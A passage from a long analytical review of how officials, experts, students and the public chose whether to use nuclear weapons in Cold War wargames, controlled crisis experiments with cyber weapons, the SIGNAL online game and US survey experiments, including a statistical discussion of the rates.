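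Predictions about behaviour outside the archived games depend on which of the two reasons mattered more. If American players held back mainly because they feared retaliation, they should become more willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that cannot strike back. If they held back mainly because they considered the weapons militarily useless, they should become more willing when the weapons can do something conventional forces cannot, such as destroy a deeply buried target. The records do not show which of these cases would be more dangerous.

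### What this means for the nuclear taboo

As a doctoral student, Pauly presented this research at a Belfer Center seminar, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*. The seminar opened with the question of whether a normative prohibition on nuclear weapons exists. Other scholars had cast doubt on such a norm among the American public, and Pauly proposed to study the people who would advise on the decision to use the weapons. The published article dropped the word "taboo" from its title and concluded that the players' statements best fit concerns about deterrence, practicality and reputation.

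Ludvik goes further and sees a notable lack of support for the taboo. He reasons that policymakers who had absorbed the norm would have referred to it clearly, but ethical arguments appear in only two or three of the 26 games, which suggests that few had. He also notes that Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the professionals. Knowledge of what nuclear weapons do might explain that difference, but a moral norm shared by the whole society would not obviously do so.

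The EPSILON 72 discussion is better evidence against a strict taboo than the low count is. A strict taboo would make using nuclear weapons unthinkable, but these players considered it. They asked what the weapons would achieve and what the enemy would do next, and they objected because they got no good answers. People who reason this way might choose to use nuclear weapons if the answers changed.

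A weaker norm is harder to rule out, because players may have kept moral objections to themselves, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests RAND's analysts did. Many of those analysts had fled from or lived through the Second World War, and few took nuclear war lightly. Something similar could explain DETEX, where players rejected a weapon that the designers had made as attractive as they could. The players' stated doubts about its effectiveness may be only part of the explanation. But by this reasoning almost any practical objection could be a hidden moral one, and then no record could count as evidence against the taboo.

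Reputation is the most awkward category for both sides of the debate. In eight games, players worried about how nuclear use would look. Ludvik rightly counts this as a calculation of consequences, but a country that uses a nuclear weapon loses standing largely because other people think it is wrong to do so. The players may not have shared this norm, but they expected others to enforce it. If this reading is right, the norm influenced American decisions in more games than the three in which players explicitly discussed ethics.

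The records seem to be evidence against the idea that most officials consciously held and openly cited a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons. Moral unease may still have been behind their practical arguments, and the records give some support to the idea that officials feared breaking a norm that others held. Officials' statements alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because different motives can lead to the same statement. An experiment that varied the opponent's ability to retaliate could distinguish them, but the Cold War organisers almost never ran the same scenario twice.

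### Archival work since 2018

Pauly's study encouraged others to treat old game files as data. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) explain how political scientists can use archived games to develop and test theories, and discuss the accompanying problems of recruitment, bias and generalisation. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) shows what scholars can learn from an archive when they also reconstruct the rules and the designers' aims. Fuller histories of this kind would answer many of Ludvik's questions about the scenarios.

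The records are becoming easier to access. Hoover has built a collection under Jacquelyn Schneider, the political scientist who directs its wargaming programme, and one part of the catalogue lists 51 declassified items under strategic crisis games. They include papers on SIGMA I-62, and the catalogue also has a memo and a list of teams for the Camp David game. The same part of the catalogue includes ten withdrawal sheets, which archivists leave in place of papers they have removed. If officials are more likely to withhold files in which players used nuclear weapons, a count of nuclear use based on open files will be too low, though nobody has shown that they do this.

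In larger collections, it is harder to decide what counts as a wargame. Schneider helped write the list of features that political scientists now use to define the term, but says in a Hoover Institution interview that the list "in no way corresponds" to how people have used the word historically. Researchers counting nuclear use across an archive will have to decide which items are comparable, and a broad definition could considerably change the rate of nuclear use they find.

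IDA, a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, reports that American intelligence saw the Warsaw Pact cross the nuclear threshold in every military exercise it observed between 1961 and 1970. The United States held nine nuclear exercises in the same period. The Warsaw Pact record does not show that the Soviet side lacked reluctance to use nuclear weapons, because forces in an exercise are usually practising a plan. If the plan includes a nuclear phase, they carry it out without deciding whether to start one. IDA also concludes that each side misjudged the other's capabilities and intentions despite watching its exercises closely.

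*Politically Unthinkable* (2024) addresses the related question of why nuclear use is common in planners' scenarios when no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It argues that scenarios tend to leave out the political difficulty of deciding to use nuclear weapons, and its main case is the Cold War debate about a Soviet first strike. The free-play games fit this argument fairly well. Political and military participants had to argue about the decision in the same room before anyone could act on it, and in 24 of Pauly's 26 games no nuclear attack followed.

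## Controlled experiments with teams of experts

Between 2018 and 2020, Schneider and colleagues ran wargames to study how hacking might affect nuclear stability. They gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the enemy from launching its missiles. This came close to the experiment missing from the Cold War records, one that varies only the enemy's ability to retaliate. Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons.

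### The International Crisis Wargame

Every team in the game governs the same invented country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, is equally strong, and both can deliver nuclear weapons by land, sea and air. They dispute the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity.

In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a region, sends in security forces and declares the region under its own rule. It threatens to defend its gains by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and, according to the briefing, is considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The organisers tell players that the second scenario continues the story but does not depend on what they did in the first. Playing both takes about three hours.

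Before the discussion, each team received two intelligence sheets. One covered whether the team had a cyber weapon against Other State's nuclear command system, and the other whether Other State had such a weapon against Our State's. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team the weapon only, a vulnerability to Other State's weapon only, both, or neither. They described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same words: each attack had a high probability of success and would block nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. A weapon this effective is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised command system with few backups. The researchers chose this extreme case because they reasoned that if even this weapon changed nothing, weaker ones would not matter either.

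Schneider and colleagues' response form listed sixteen actions, including diplomacy, economic punishment, nuclear alert and "Nuclear Attack", so every team that did not choose a nuclear attack had the option in front of it. The form did not ask about scale, so a single tactical weapon and an all-out attack would count the same. Some of the recorded attacks may also have been conditional, because players wrote many "if-then" plans, in which an action depended on what Other State did next. The game had no opponent or rulings to determine whether those conditions were met.

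The 580 players formed 115 teams. Fifty-six per cent described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, 26 per cent were in mid-career, and 18 per cent were students or new to their field. Only 16 per cent had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons, an average of less than one person per team. Some sessions were much more specialised than others. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, supplied technical experts and younger policy staff, while naval officers made up most of the teams in Norway and Argentina. Indian and Pakistani experts played the first scenario in Bangkok after a round of unofficial talks. The MIT and Tufts sessions included graduate students.

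This mixture allows a rough check on whether expertise matters. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that nuclear experts made their teams more cautious. In an interview with The Record, *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that cyber experts and nuclear experts play crises "very similarly". The cyber experts differed mainly in the details of their plans, such as calling up reserves to help defend the country's networks.

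The players seem to have taken the exercise seriously. Many of their plans discussed a port in the Gray Region that appeared only in their booklets, not in the oral briefing. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to other people as a survey, 73 per cent answered questions about its content correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent of those who played an online version of the game. The players' careful reading rules out the simplest explanation for odd results, that they had not understood the situation, but it does not show that they felt the pressure of a real crisis.

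### Nuclear use and restraint in the two scenarios

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. Many wanted to restore the status quo, and 30 per cent of the plans mentioned international support. A third of the teams ordered a nuclear alert, but none ordered a nuclear attack.

The teams behaved very differently once Other State had invaded. In the second scenario, 85 per cent ordered air attacks, 78 per cent attacks at sea and 88 per cent special forces operations. The proportion ordering a nuclear alert rose to 81 per cent. But only 37 per cent sent troops into Other State's territory, and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Most of these teams were fighting a major conventional war, so their restraint did not extend to the use of force in general.

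| What the team had | Teams in first scenario | Ordered a nuclear alert in first scenario | Teams in second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 27 | 41% | 24 | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 30 | 38% | 26 | 11% |
| Weakness only | 30 | 28% | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 28 | 28% | 24 | 0% |
| All teams | 115 | 33% | 97 | 9% |

The percentages in the last column represent few teams. Those for the separate conditions work out at five and three teams, or eight in total, whereas 9 per cent of 97 is nine. Schneider and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it hardly affects the main comparison. If eight uses had fallen at random among the 97 teams, the chance of all eight being among the 50 teams with a cyber weapon would have been about 1 in 270. However, a gap at least as large as the one between 21 and 11 per cent, in the same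 direction, would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time, so the results do not establish that also having a weakness made teams with the weapon more cautious.

The overall figure of 9 per cent is also imprecise, since with 97 independent teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 17 per cent. Across both scenarios, the nine uses make up about 4 per cent of 212 plans. Anyone using the 9 per cent figure as a standard for AI models should specify that it refers to teams facing an invasion and a possible nuclear strike, half of which had a remarkable cyber weapon.

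### What no uses in 115 teams implies

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but the true rate of use could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in a limited number of trials.

Suppose each team had the same independent probability *p* of using nuclear weapons. The chance that none of the 115 would do so is (1 − *p*)¹¹⁵. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

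(1 − *p*)¹¹⁵ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 115 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/115, or 2.6 per cent. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. If an event never occurs in a reasonably large number of trials, three divided by the number of trials gives an upper bound on its probability at 95 per cent confidence.

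The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 2.6 per cent, or one team in 38. This upper bound is far lower than the 53 per cent that the full equation gives for the four peaceful rounds of RAND's political game. But a rate of 2.6 per cent per team would still be alarming in a real crisis. If two opposing governments each independently had that chance of firing, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 5 per cent.

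The calculation assumes that the teams were independent. They discussed the scenario separately, but teams at the same session shared facilitators and often had similar backgrounds. If the 115 teams were therefore equivalent to only 60 independent ones, the bound would rise to 5 per cent. The second scenario may show such clustering, since three of the nine uses came from the session at Stanford.

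The bound also applies only to the first scenario, which gave teams little reason to use nuclear weapons. Other State had seized a region, but Our State was not losing a major war and still had diplomatic and conventional options, so the scenario hardly tested whether leaders facing defeat would gamble on using them. It was a better test of pre-emption than many of the Cold War games, because some teams had a weakness that put their nuclear forces at risk.

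### Confidence and fear

The second scenario gave teams a stronger reason to pre-empt, because the briefing included the possibility that the enemy might strike first. In the *F/S* test, a cyber weapon that blocks retaliation lowers *F*, the losses a team expects if it strikes first. A weakness in the team's own command system should raise *p*, the chance of an enemy strike, because an enemy that can block retaliation has less to fear from attacking. Both should make nuclear use more attractive, but only the cyber weapon was associated with nuclear use. None of the 23 teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, although a sample that small is still compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 12 per cent.

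Schneider and colleagues found that the weakness tended to make teams cautious. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought that it had led to nuclear restraint. No team's plan listed fear about the weakness as a reason for using nuclear weapons. However, some of this caution did not come from reluctance. One player explained that, because of the enemy's cyber weapon, the team had not expected to be able to launch at all.

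Teams with the cyber weapon generally trusted it. Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence, because players tended to rely on the weapon and play down their weakness, even though the intelligence sheets presented both with the same uncertainty. Several teams planned to repair the weakness, although according to the sheets it was unclear how to do so. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included an attack on the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them built their plans around it.

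That last result has a more ordinary explanation. The response form offered "Cyber Attack on Nuclear C3" (the nuclear command system) to every team, including those not given the weapon, so some players may have taken the idea from the form. Teams that relied on the weapon were also partly just believing their briefing, which gave it a "high probability of success". Because the weapon was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that having it raised the rate of nuclear use. The evidence that misplaced confidence was the reason is weaker, because it comes from what players wrote in their plans and surveys, and Schneider and colleagues did not vary confidence separately.

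The number of teams using nuclear weapons rose from none of 47 without the cyber weapon to eight of 50 (16 per cent) with it. This looks like deterrence, at least for the teams that changed their behaviour. If a moral norm had made nuclear use unthinkable, weakening the enemy's ability to retaliate should have made no difference. Schneider and colleagues still conclude that the nuclear taboo remained strong in their sample, and one player described firing nuclear weapons as a "Rubicon" that the team did not want to cross first.

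The other 42 teams with the weapon are harder to interpret. They may have accepted the nuclear taboo, since they held back even though they might have been able to escape retaliation. But they may also have doubted that the weapon's effect would last long enough, and so still feared a nuclear reply. The weapon made nuclear use less dangerous, but also less necessary, because it gave teams a way to reduce the nuclear threat without firing nuclear weapons. A cleaner experiment would give some teams an enemy that could not retaliate at all.

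Group discussion probably lowered the rate as well. One player who acted as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the nuclear arsenal. Another proposed disabling the enemy's second-strike forces with the cyber weapon and then attacking with nuclear weapons, but the rest of the team refused. The 9 per cent figure measures what groups agreed to do, and the number of individuals willing to fire must have been larger than the number of teams that did. A real head of state may be much harder to overrule than a volunteer playing the role.

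### Dangerous steps short of nuclear use

Many of the teams that refused to fire nuclear weapons still took steps that could have led to a nuclear war. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon attacked the enemy's nuclear command system, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Players often called this less escalatory because it was covert and hard to trace. But an enemy that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might well see the loss as the start of a nuclear attack.

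Fear seems to have contributed to these cyber attacks, although it did not lead to nuclear use. One team with both the cyber weapon and the weakness wrote that it had to assume the enemy was already inside its system, so it would attack the enemy's system to buy time. In the first scenario, however, 45 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, roughly twice the rate among teams with both. The prospect of a cyber attack in return apparently deterred some teams early in the crisis, but no longer did once the enemy had invaded.

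Counterforce was also common. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to do so with a cyber attack. Nineteen of those combined it with other methods, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Schneider and colleagues see this as a serious danger, because a government whose cyber weapon might stop working at any time has an incentive to attack nuclear forces by conventional means while it still can.

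The nuclear alerts are more ambiguous. Other State had already mobilised its own nuclear forces, so an alert in the second scenario could be a sensible precaution. One team ordered an alert to make its forces less vulnerable and told them not to fire. Nearly 90 per cent of the teams with the cyber weapon ordered an alert in that scenario, which Schneider and colleagues interpret as preparation for the enemy's reaction to their own counterforce attacks. In the first scenario, teams with the weapon also ordered alerts more often, but with groups of about 30 the difference could easily be due to chance.

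Some teams worried that a cyber attack would cut their leaders off from the missiles, so they delegated launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate retaliation. One team without a cyber weapon proposed to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues quote several such plans but do not count them, and the form had no box for delegation or automation, so the share of teams that made such plans is unknown.

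The teams had no opponent, so the games could not show how their plans might interact. In the first scenario, one team authorised lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. If it had kept that policy in the second scenario and faced a team with the cyber weapon, a successful attack on its command system would have met the condition for nuclear retaliation. More than four in five teams with the cyber weapon attacked the enemy's command system. Together, the two teams' plans could have started a nuclear war, even though neither team would have ticked "Nuclear Attack" or been counted in the 9 per cent.

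How plausible this is depends on how real command systems are built. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that a centralised network with a few large hubs is efficient but encourages deliberate escalation, because an attacker can be fairly sure of causing lasting damage. A network with many small hubs and alternative routes makes the attacker less certain. But if it carries both conventional and nuclear traffic, an attack on one may accidentally damage the other. The game tested something close to the centralised network.

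### Players who knew more or less about a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an experiment in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players were more consistently expert than those in the International Crisis Wargame, but there were far fewer of them.

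The players advised Green State, which was defending a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Green State and Purple State could each retaliate after a nuclear attack. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple State's use of AI in its armed forces and decision-making. One group knew the extent of Purple State's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that they existed.

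Purple State escalated in each of the three rounds, regardless of what the players did as Green State. In the first, players responded to a crisis by choosing three options from a menu of 24. The menu offered six levels of pressure for each of four kinds of action, which were diplomatic, informational, military and economic. In the second, Purple State hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange State with about 20 cruise missiles, killing four Green State advisers. In the third, it struck across the region and damaged early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases that Green State's nuclear forces depended on. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green State carried out further strikes.

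CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups handled the initial crisis. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of action, and nobody relied on military options alone. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds. Even after the regional strikes, players mostly expected conventional attacks on their nuclear forces rather than a nuclear strike.

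Their military responses did differ in the third round. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes to leave room for a settlement. Those who did not know chose a heavier conventional attack, arguing that Green State had to escalate in order to de-escalate. Neither group used nuclear weapons in that round.

This result is evidence of nuclear restraint only if the players could have chosen a nuclear strike. CSIS writes that the design made players confront the threat of limited nuclear use in a counterforce role, but it does not mention a nuclear strike among the players' own options when it discusses the results. Even if they had that option, by the rule of three, a nuclear-use rate of up to about 10 per cent would be consistent with none of 29 players choosing it. That estimate also assumes that the players chose independently, whereas these players discussed the crisis with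 the rest of their group before choosing.

The small sample also weakens the finding that knowing about a rival's AI made little difference. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test would usually miss any effect smaller than about one standard deviation. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players, including more from outside the United States.

Uncertainty is too broad a category to predict whether a government will hold back. In Schneider and colleagues' International Crisis Wargame, players with a weakness became more cautious when they doubted whether their own nuclear weapons would work. The less informed CSIS group attacked more heavily. Its players did not know how the enemy made decisions, so they preferred to destroy the enemy's weapons, the one part of its forces they felt sure about.

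### Expert games since then

More recent games have tended to have either expert players or an experimental design with many repetitions, and only occasionally both. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports an experiment in which 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Its main purpose was to compare their choices with those of language models.

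Schneider also continued her own series with *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, which varied the structure of the early-warning network in one set of games and cyber weaknesses in nuclear platforms in another. Teams played two moves with fixed adjudication, so they had to deal with consequences that the earlier International Crisis Wargame had left out. According to the Hoover Institution, the games are part of a larger effort to compare crisis decisions across countries and cultures. That would address another limitation of the International Crisis Wargame, where 71 per cent of the players were American.

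Several games in 2026 asked experts directly about nuclear escalation but were not controlled experiments. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, brought together 15 people with policy, political and defence backgrounds to study the thresholds for nuclear first use. Its game had one Red team and one Blue team, so nobody can tell whether the outcome came from the scenario or from the particular players.

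The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote nuclear use into its scenario. In the game behind its *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), Russia used a nuclear weapon on a limited scale to avoid defeat in a war that began in the Baltic. North Korea then threatened South Korea with a demonstration explosion. Such a game can show how experts respond after someone else has used a nuclear weapon, but its scripted nuclear explosions should not be counted as players' decisions.

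In material for a January 2026 workshop, CGSR (2026) observed that organisers had designed only a few wargames to build knowledge scientifically. The shortage is especially clear for wargames on AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes experiments in which some teams have an AI adviser and others do not.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, a deterrence game called Tantalus that 1,090 people played in 394 groups. Each player first chooses an action in private and then sees any threats that other players have made. If a threat is relevant to the planned action, the player may change that action before it takes effect. The researchers can therefore observe someone preparing to attack and then deciding against it, which records of real crises almost never show.

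Nuclear threats persuaded players to change their plans more often than cyber threats did. This supports the idea that fear of nuclear retaliation restrains people in games, and it is more direct evidence than a player's later explanation, because the researchers know what the player intended to do before the threat. Booth and Reddie do not report how many of the players were experts, though. They also do not report how often anyone carried out a nuclear threat, so their experiment gives no rate of nuclear use to compare with the 9 per cent from the International Crisis Wargame.

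## Surveys and games with students and the public

Nearly all the players in the games described so far worked in national security or studied it. Their restraint may have come from that background, or most people may share that restraint. Surveys seem to support the first explanation, since about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city in the best-known one. But the respondents answered alone, and their scenario removed the main objections that officials had raised in Cold War games. These differences may explain as much of the gap between the players and the public as expertise does.

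### Survey experiments on nuclear strikes

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used one to measure Americans' aversion to using nuclear weapons and found it weak. Support for using them rose sharply when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. People who opposed using them seemed to worry mainly about precedent, fearing that other states might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. The players in Pauly's Cold War records also cared whether the weapons would be useful, but they mentioned precedent in only one of 26 games.

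*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in a fictional war with Iran. Respondents, whom Washington Monthly describes as three nationally representative groups of adults, read mock Associated Press articles in which Iran attacks the United States in response to economic sanctions. The United States expects to win the ground war but lose about 20,000 soldiers. It could instead end the war with a nuclear strike on a city.

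In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 per cent of respondents supported the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Support was still almost 60 per cent when it would kill two million, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery disputed this picture of the public three years later. In their own survey, according to UMass Amherst, over 80 per cent of Americans said that civilians should never be the object of attack in war. Both results can be true, because someone may hold this principle in general and still abandon it after reading an article in which upholding it would mean losing 20,000 soldiers. Such a norm is weaker than a taboo, but people who hold it are not indifferent to civilian deaths.

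Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment used Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the run-up to the 2016 election. Polls from the Iran War, which began when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, allow a rough check on the Iran scenario. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed American polls from the war's first weeks. Support for the war approached 50 per cent in some early polls and fell after the first week. Majorities thought that diplomacy had not been exhausted and that the war was going badly.

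These polls were about the war as a whole, and in Sagan and Valentino's scenario Iran attacks first. But the polls show how much people must take as given when they answer a survey about a hypothetical war. Respondents to the scenario had to accept that the United States would win and that the bomb would end the war. In a real war people argue about such things, and some would oppose a nuclear strike because they didn't believe it would work.

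### How support changes with the numbers

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the largest recent follow-up. In autumn 2024, a sample of 2,957 American adults answered one of fourteen versions of the Iran survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents chose between a nuclear strike and continuing the ground war. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or two million civilians.

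| Survey | American deaths if the ground war continued | Support for strike killing 100,000 | Support for strike killing two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | 60% | Almost 60% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 100 | Over 20% | Over 20% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Support was lower than in the earlier survey even when twice as many American lives were at stake. This may be partly because Sagan's figures count people who approved of a strike, while the 2024 respondents had to say which option they preferred. A person can approve of a president's decision without having wanted it. The surveys also used different samples and took place at different times. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) dates the original survey to 2015. American public support for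 a strike is clearly not fixed at 60 per cent.

In 2024, about 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war rather than a nuclear strike. Many respondents who chose the ground war gave moral reasons, and others expected a nuclear strike to turn the world against the United States or lead other countries to use their own nuclear weapons. But more than a fifth of respondents would have killed at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers. Among the most punitive respondents, over 40 per cent would have. The researchers measured punitiveness with eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave the punitive answer to at least five questions were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who gave it to one or none.

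Punitiveness also accounted for most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 44 per cent of Republicans and 21 per cent of Democrats preferred the smaller strike. Among highly punitive respondents, both figures were 47 per cent. Differences this large between individuals are a problem for small games, where the outcome could depend on which four or five people play.

The survey also tested prospect theory, a model of how people judge losses and gains, which predicts that each additional death matters less to people as the death toll grows. As predicted, a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero attracted more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers.

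Later in the survey, everyone could choose the ground war or either strike. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. The smaller strike became more acceptable to them once it was the less terrible of two nuclear options. In this group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which one called "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support hardly changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent when the larger strike was added.

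### SIGNAL

Governments that build lower-yield nuclear weapons may be making nuclear war more likely if a smaller option makes people more willing to cross the nuclear threshold. Supporters argue that these weapons deter an enemy from using its own, because a limited response is more credible than a massive one. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested the question with SIGNAL, the online game Letchford and colleagues had helped design.

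Three players each run a fictional country for five rounds. Only two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players score points for building towns and bases, gaining resources and keeping their territory, and compete for the highest relative score.

Each round starts with a signalling phase, in which players put tokens on the parts of the map where they might act and lay action cards face down, spending one token per card. Opponents can see that a card is nuclear, but not what it does or where its owner will use it, so a player can bluff. The players then carry out the actions they want, in random order, before collecting income and paying for their population. They can negotiate throughout. Some players proposed agreements not to use nuclear weapons first, and others made alliances and broke them.

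In 209 games, the two nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six tiles of the map. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one tile and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables whatever is on one tile. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* reports that the researchers recruited the public through social media, mailing lists, campus events and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small online jobs. Some players were students at Berkeley's experimental laboratory, and others found the website by chance.

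Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both versions, a share calculated directly from the regression coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum report. The extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 per cent, and Goldblum told Popular Science that the margin of error was 20 per cent either way.

Players knew when the game would end, so they could use nuclear weapons in the last round without fear of retaliation. This explains only a small part of the nuclear use, because most games went nuclear before the last round, when retaliation was still possible. The share was 61 per cent in games with high-yield weapons only and 66 per cent in games with the additional weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

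A rate of 73 per cent looks nothing like the 9 per cent of teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. But that game gave each team one decision per scenario, while SIGNAL gave two nuclear players up to five rounds each. If every player had the same independent chance *h* of firing in each round, then:

(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.27

This makes *h* about 12 per cent, or somewhat more if many games ended early. The public players may therefore have been only slightly more willing to fire than the experts, measured per decision. The calculation is crude, and the expert teams faced an invasion and a possible nuclear attack, which many SIGNAL players did not. Still, much of the apparent gap comes from comparing a rate per game with a rate per decision.

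The published figures for individual players exactly match the figures for whole games, so they don't give a better comparison. This match would occur only if both nuclear players fired in every game that went nuclear, or if the analysis assigned each player the outcome of the whole game.

### Why the game and its survey disagreed

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people using a similar crisis scenario. It begins with a rival's plan for a military base in a nearby country, followed by a cyber attack of unknown origin and then a nuclear threat. At each stage, respondents advised their leader on what to do. The percentages below are again calculated from the published coefficients.

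| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Lower-yield and pulse weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL games with nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

In the survey, the extra weapons almost doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use. The difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance. At 95 per cent confidence, the game results are compatible with an increase in the odds of up to about 57 per cent, while the survey results imply that the odds at least doubled.

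Part of the survey effect may come from the questionnaire's format. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the extra weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. If a third of respondents had chosen each option, independently of the others, 70 per cent would have chosen at least one. The number who made nuclear use their top recommendation rose much less, and that rise could be due to chance.

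A SIGNAL player couldn't add a nuclear option as easily, because preparing the card used up a token, firing it used up resources, and the opponent had the same weapons. Reddie, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, notes that game data capture strategic interaction, which surveys do not. Nuclear use also had less room to increase in the game. Players with only high-yield weapons already fired them in nearly three-quarters of games, so there were fewer reluctant players who might have fired if given a smaller weapon.

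The survey and the game agree better on whether people replace high-yield weapons with alternatives. In the survey, the share of people recommending a high-yield weapon fell from 33 to 20 per cent when they had alternatives. High-yield use also fell in the game, but the drop was so small that it may be due to chance.

Two surveys using different scenarios found that people accept nuclear use more readily when a smaller option is available. SIGNAL, a game with a live opponent, found no clear effect. This gives reason to doubt that the survey results describe what people would do when someone could hit back, though SIGNAL is not a close model of that situation either. Its nuclear weapons destroy tiles and take away points, so the people who used them, like the RAND mathematicians' players, had little to picture beyond the score.

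### The Stanford students

Pauly's comparison of officials with students avoids some of these problems, because both groups played political-military games. The students, Stanford undergraduates in the 1960s, used nuclear weapons more readily than the professionals did. Ludvik considers this one of the study's two solid findings, and it leads him to warn against treating surveys of the public as a guide to how actual decision-makers would behave. Scientific American is more hopeful in its coverage of the 2024 surveys, suggesting that such work can reveal what might influence a leader's choice.

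The comparison suggests that the format alone was not enough to produce restraint. But nobody assigned students and officials at random to the same scenario, and Ludvik describes their games only as similar. The professional group was also mixed, since academics made up more than a third of the players in the MIT games. Officials had another reason for caution that students lacked, because they played in front of colleagues and sometimes superiors, and a reckless move could damage their standing at work.

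Schofield (2012), in *Modeling Choices in Nuclear Warfighting*, sorted students by empathy before classroom simulations of nuclear conflict and then gave them difficult positions to play, partly to see whether students with low empathy were necessarily prone to escalate. The findings on punitiveness suggest that such traits could matter a great deal, so one class of undergraduates may behave quite differently from the next.

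### Expertise, format and scenario

A group of RAND scholars argued in a letter to *Science* that data from the public are useless for this purpose because only experts in geopolitics can show how governments behave in a conflict. Reddie told *Popular Science* that they might be right but had no data to support the claim.

SIGNAL offers mixed evidence on whether expertise makes players more restrained. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26 per cent lower odds of firing first, but the result was not significant at the usual threshold. Working in national security made no clear difference to first use, and games with more national security workers were more likely to involve high-yield weapons. In the International Crisis Wargame, teams with a nuclear expert were no more restrained than the others.

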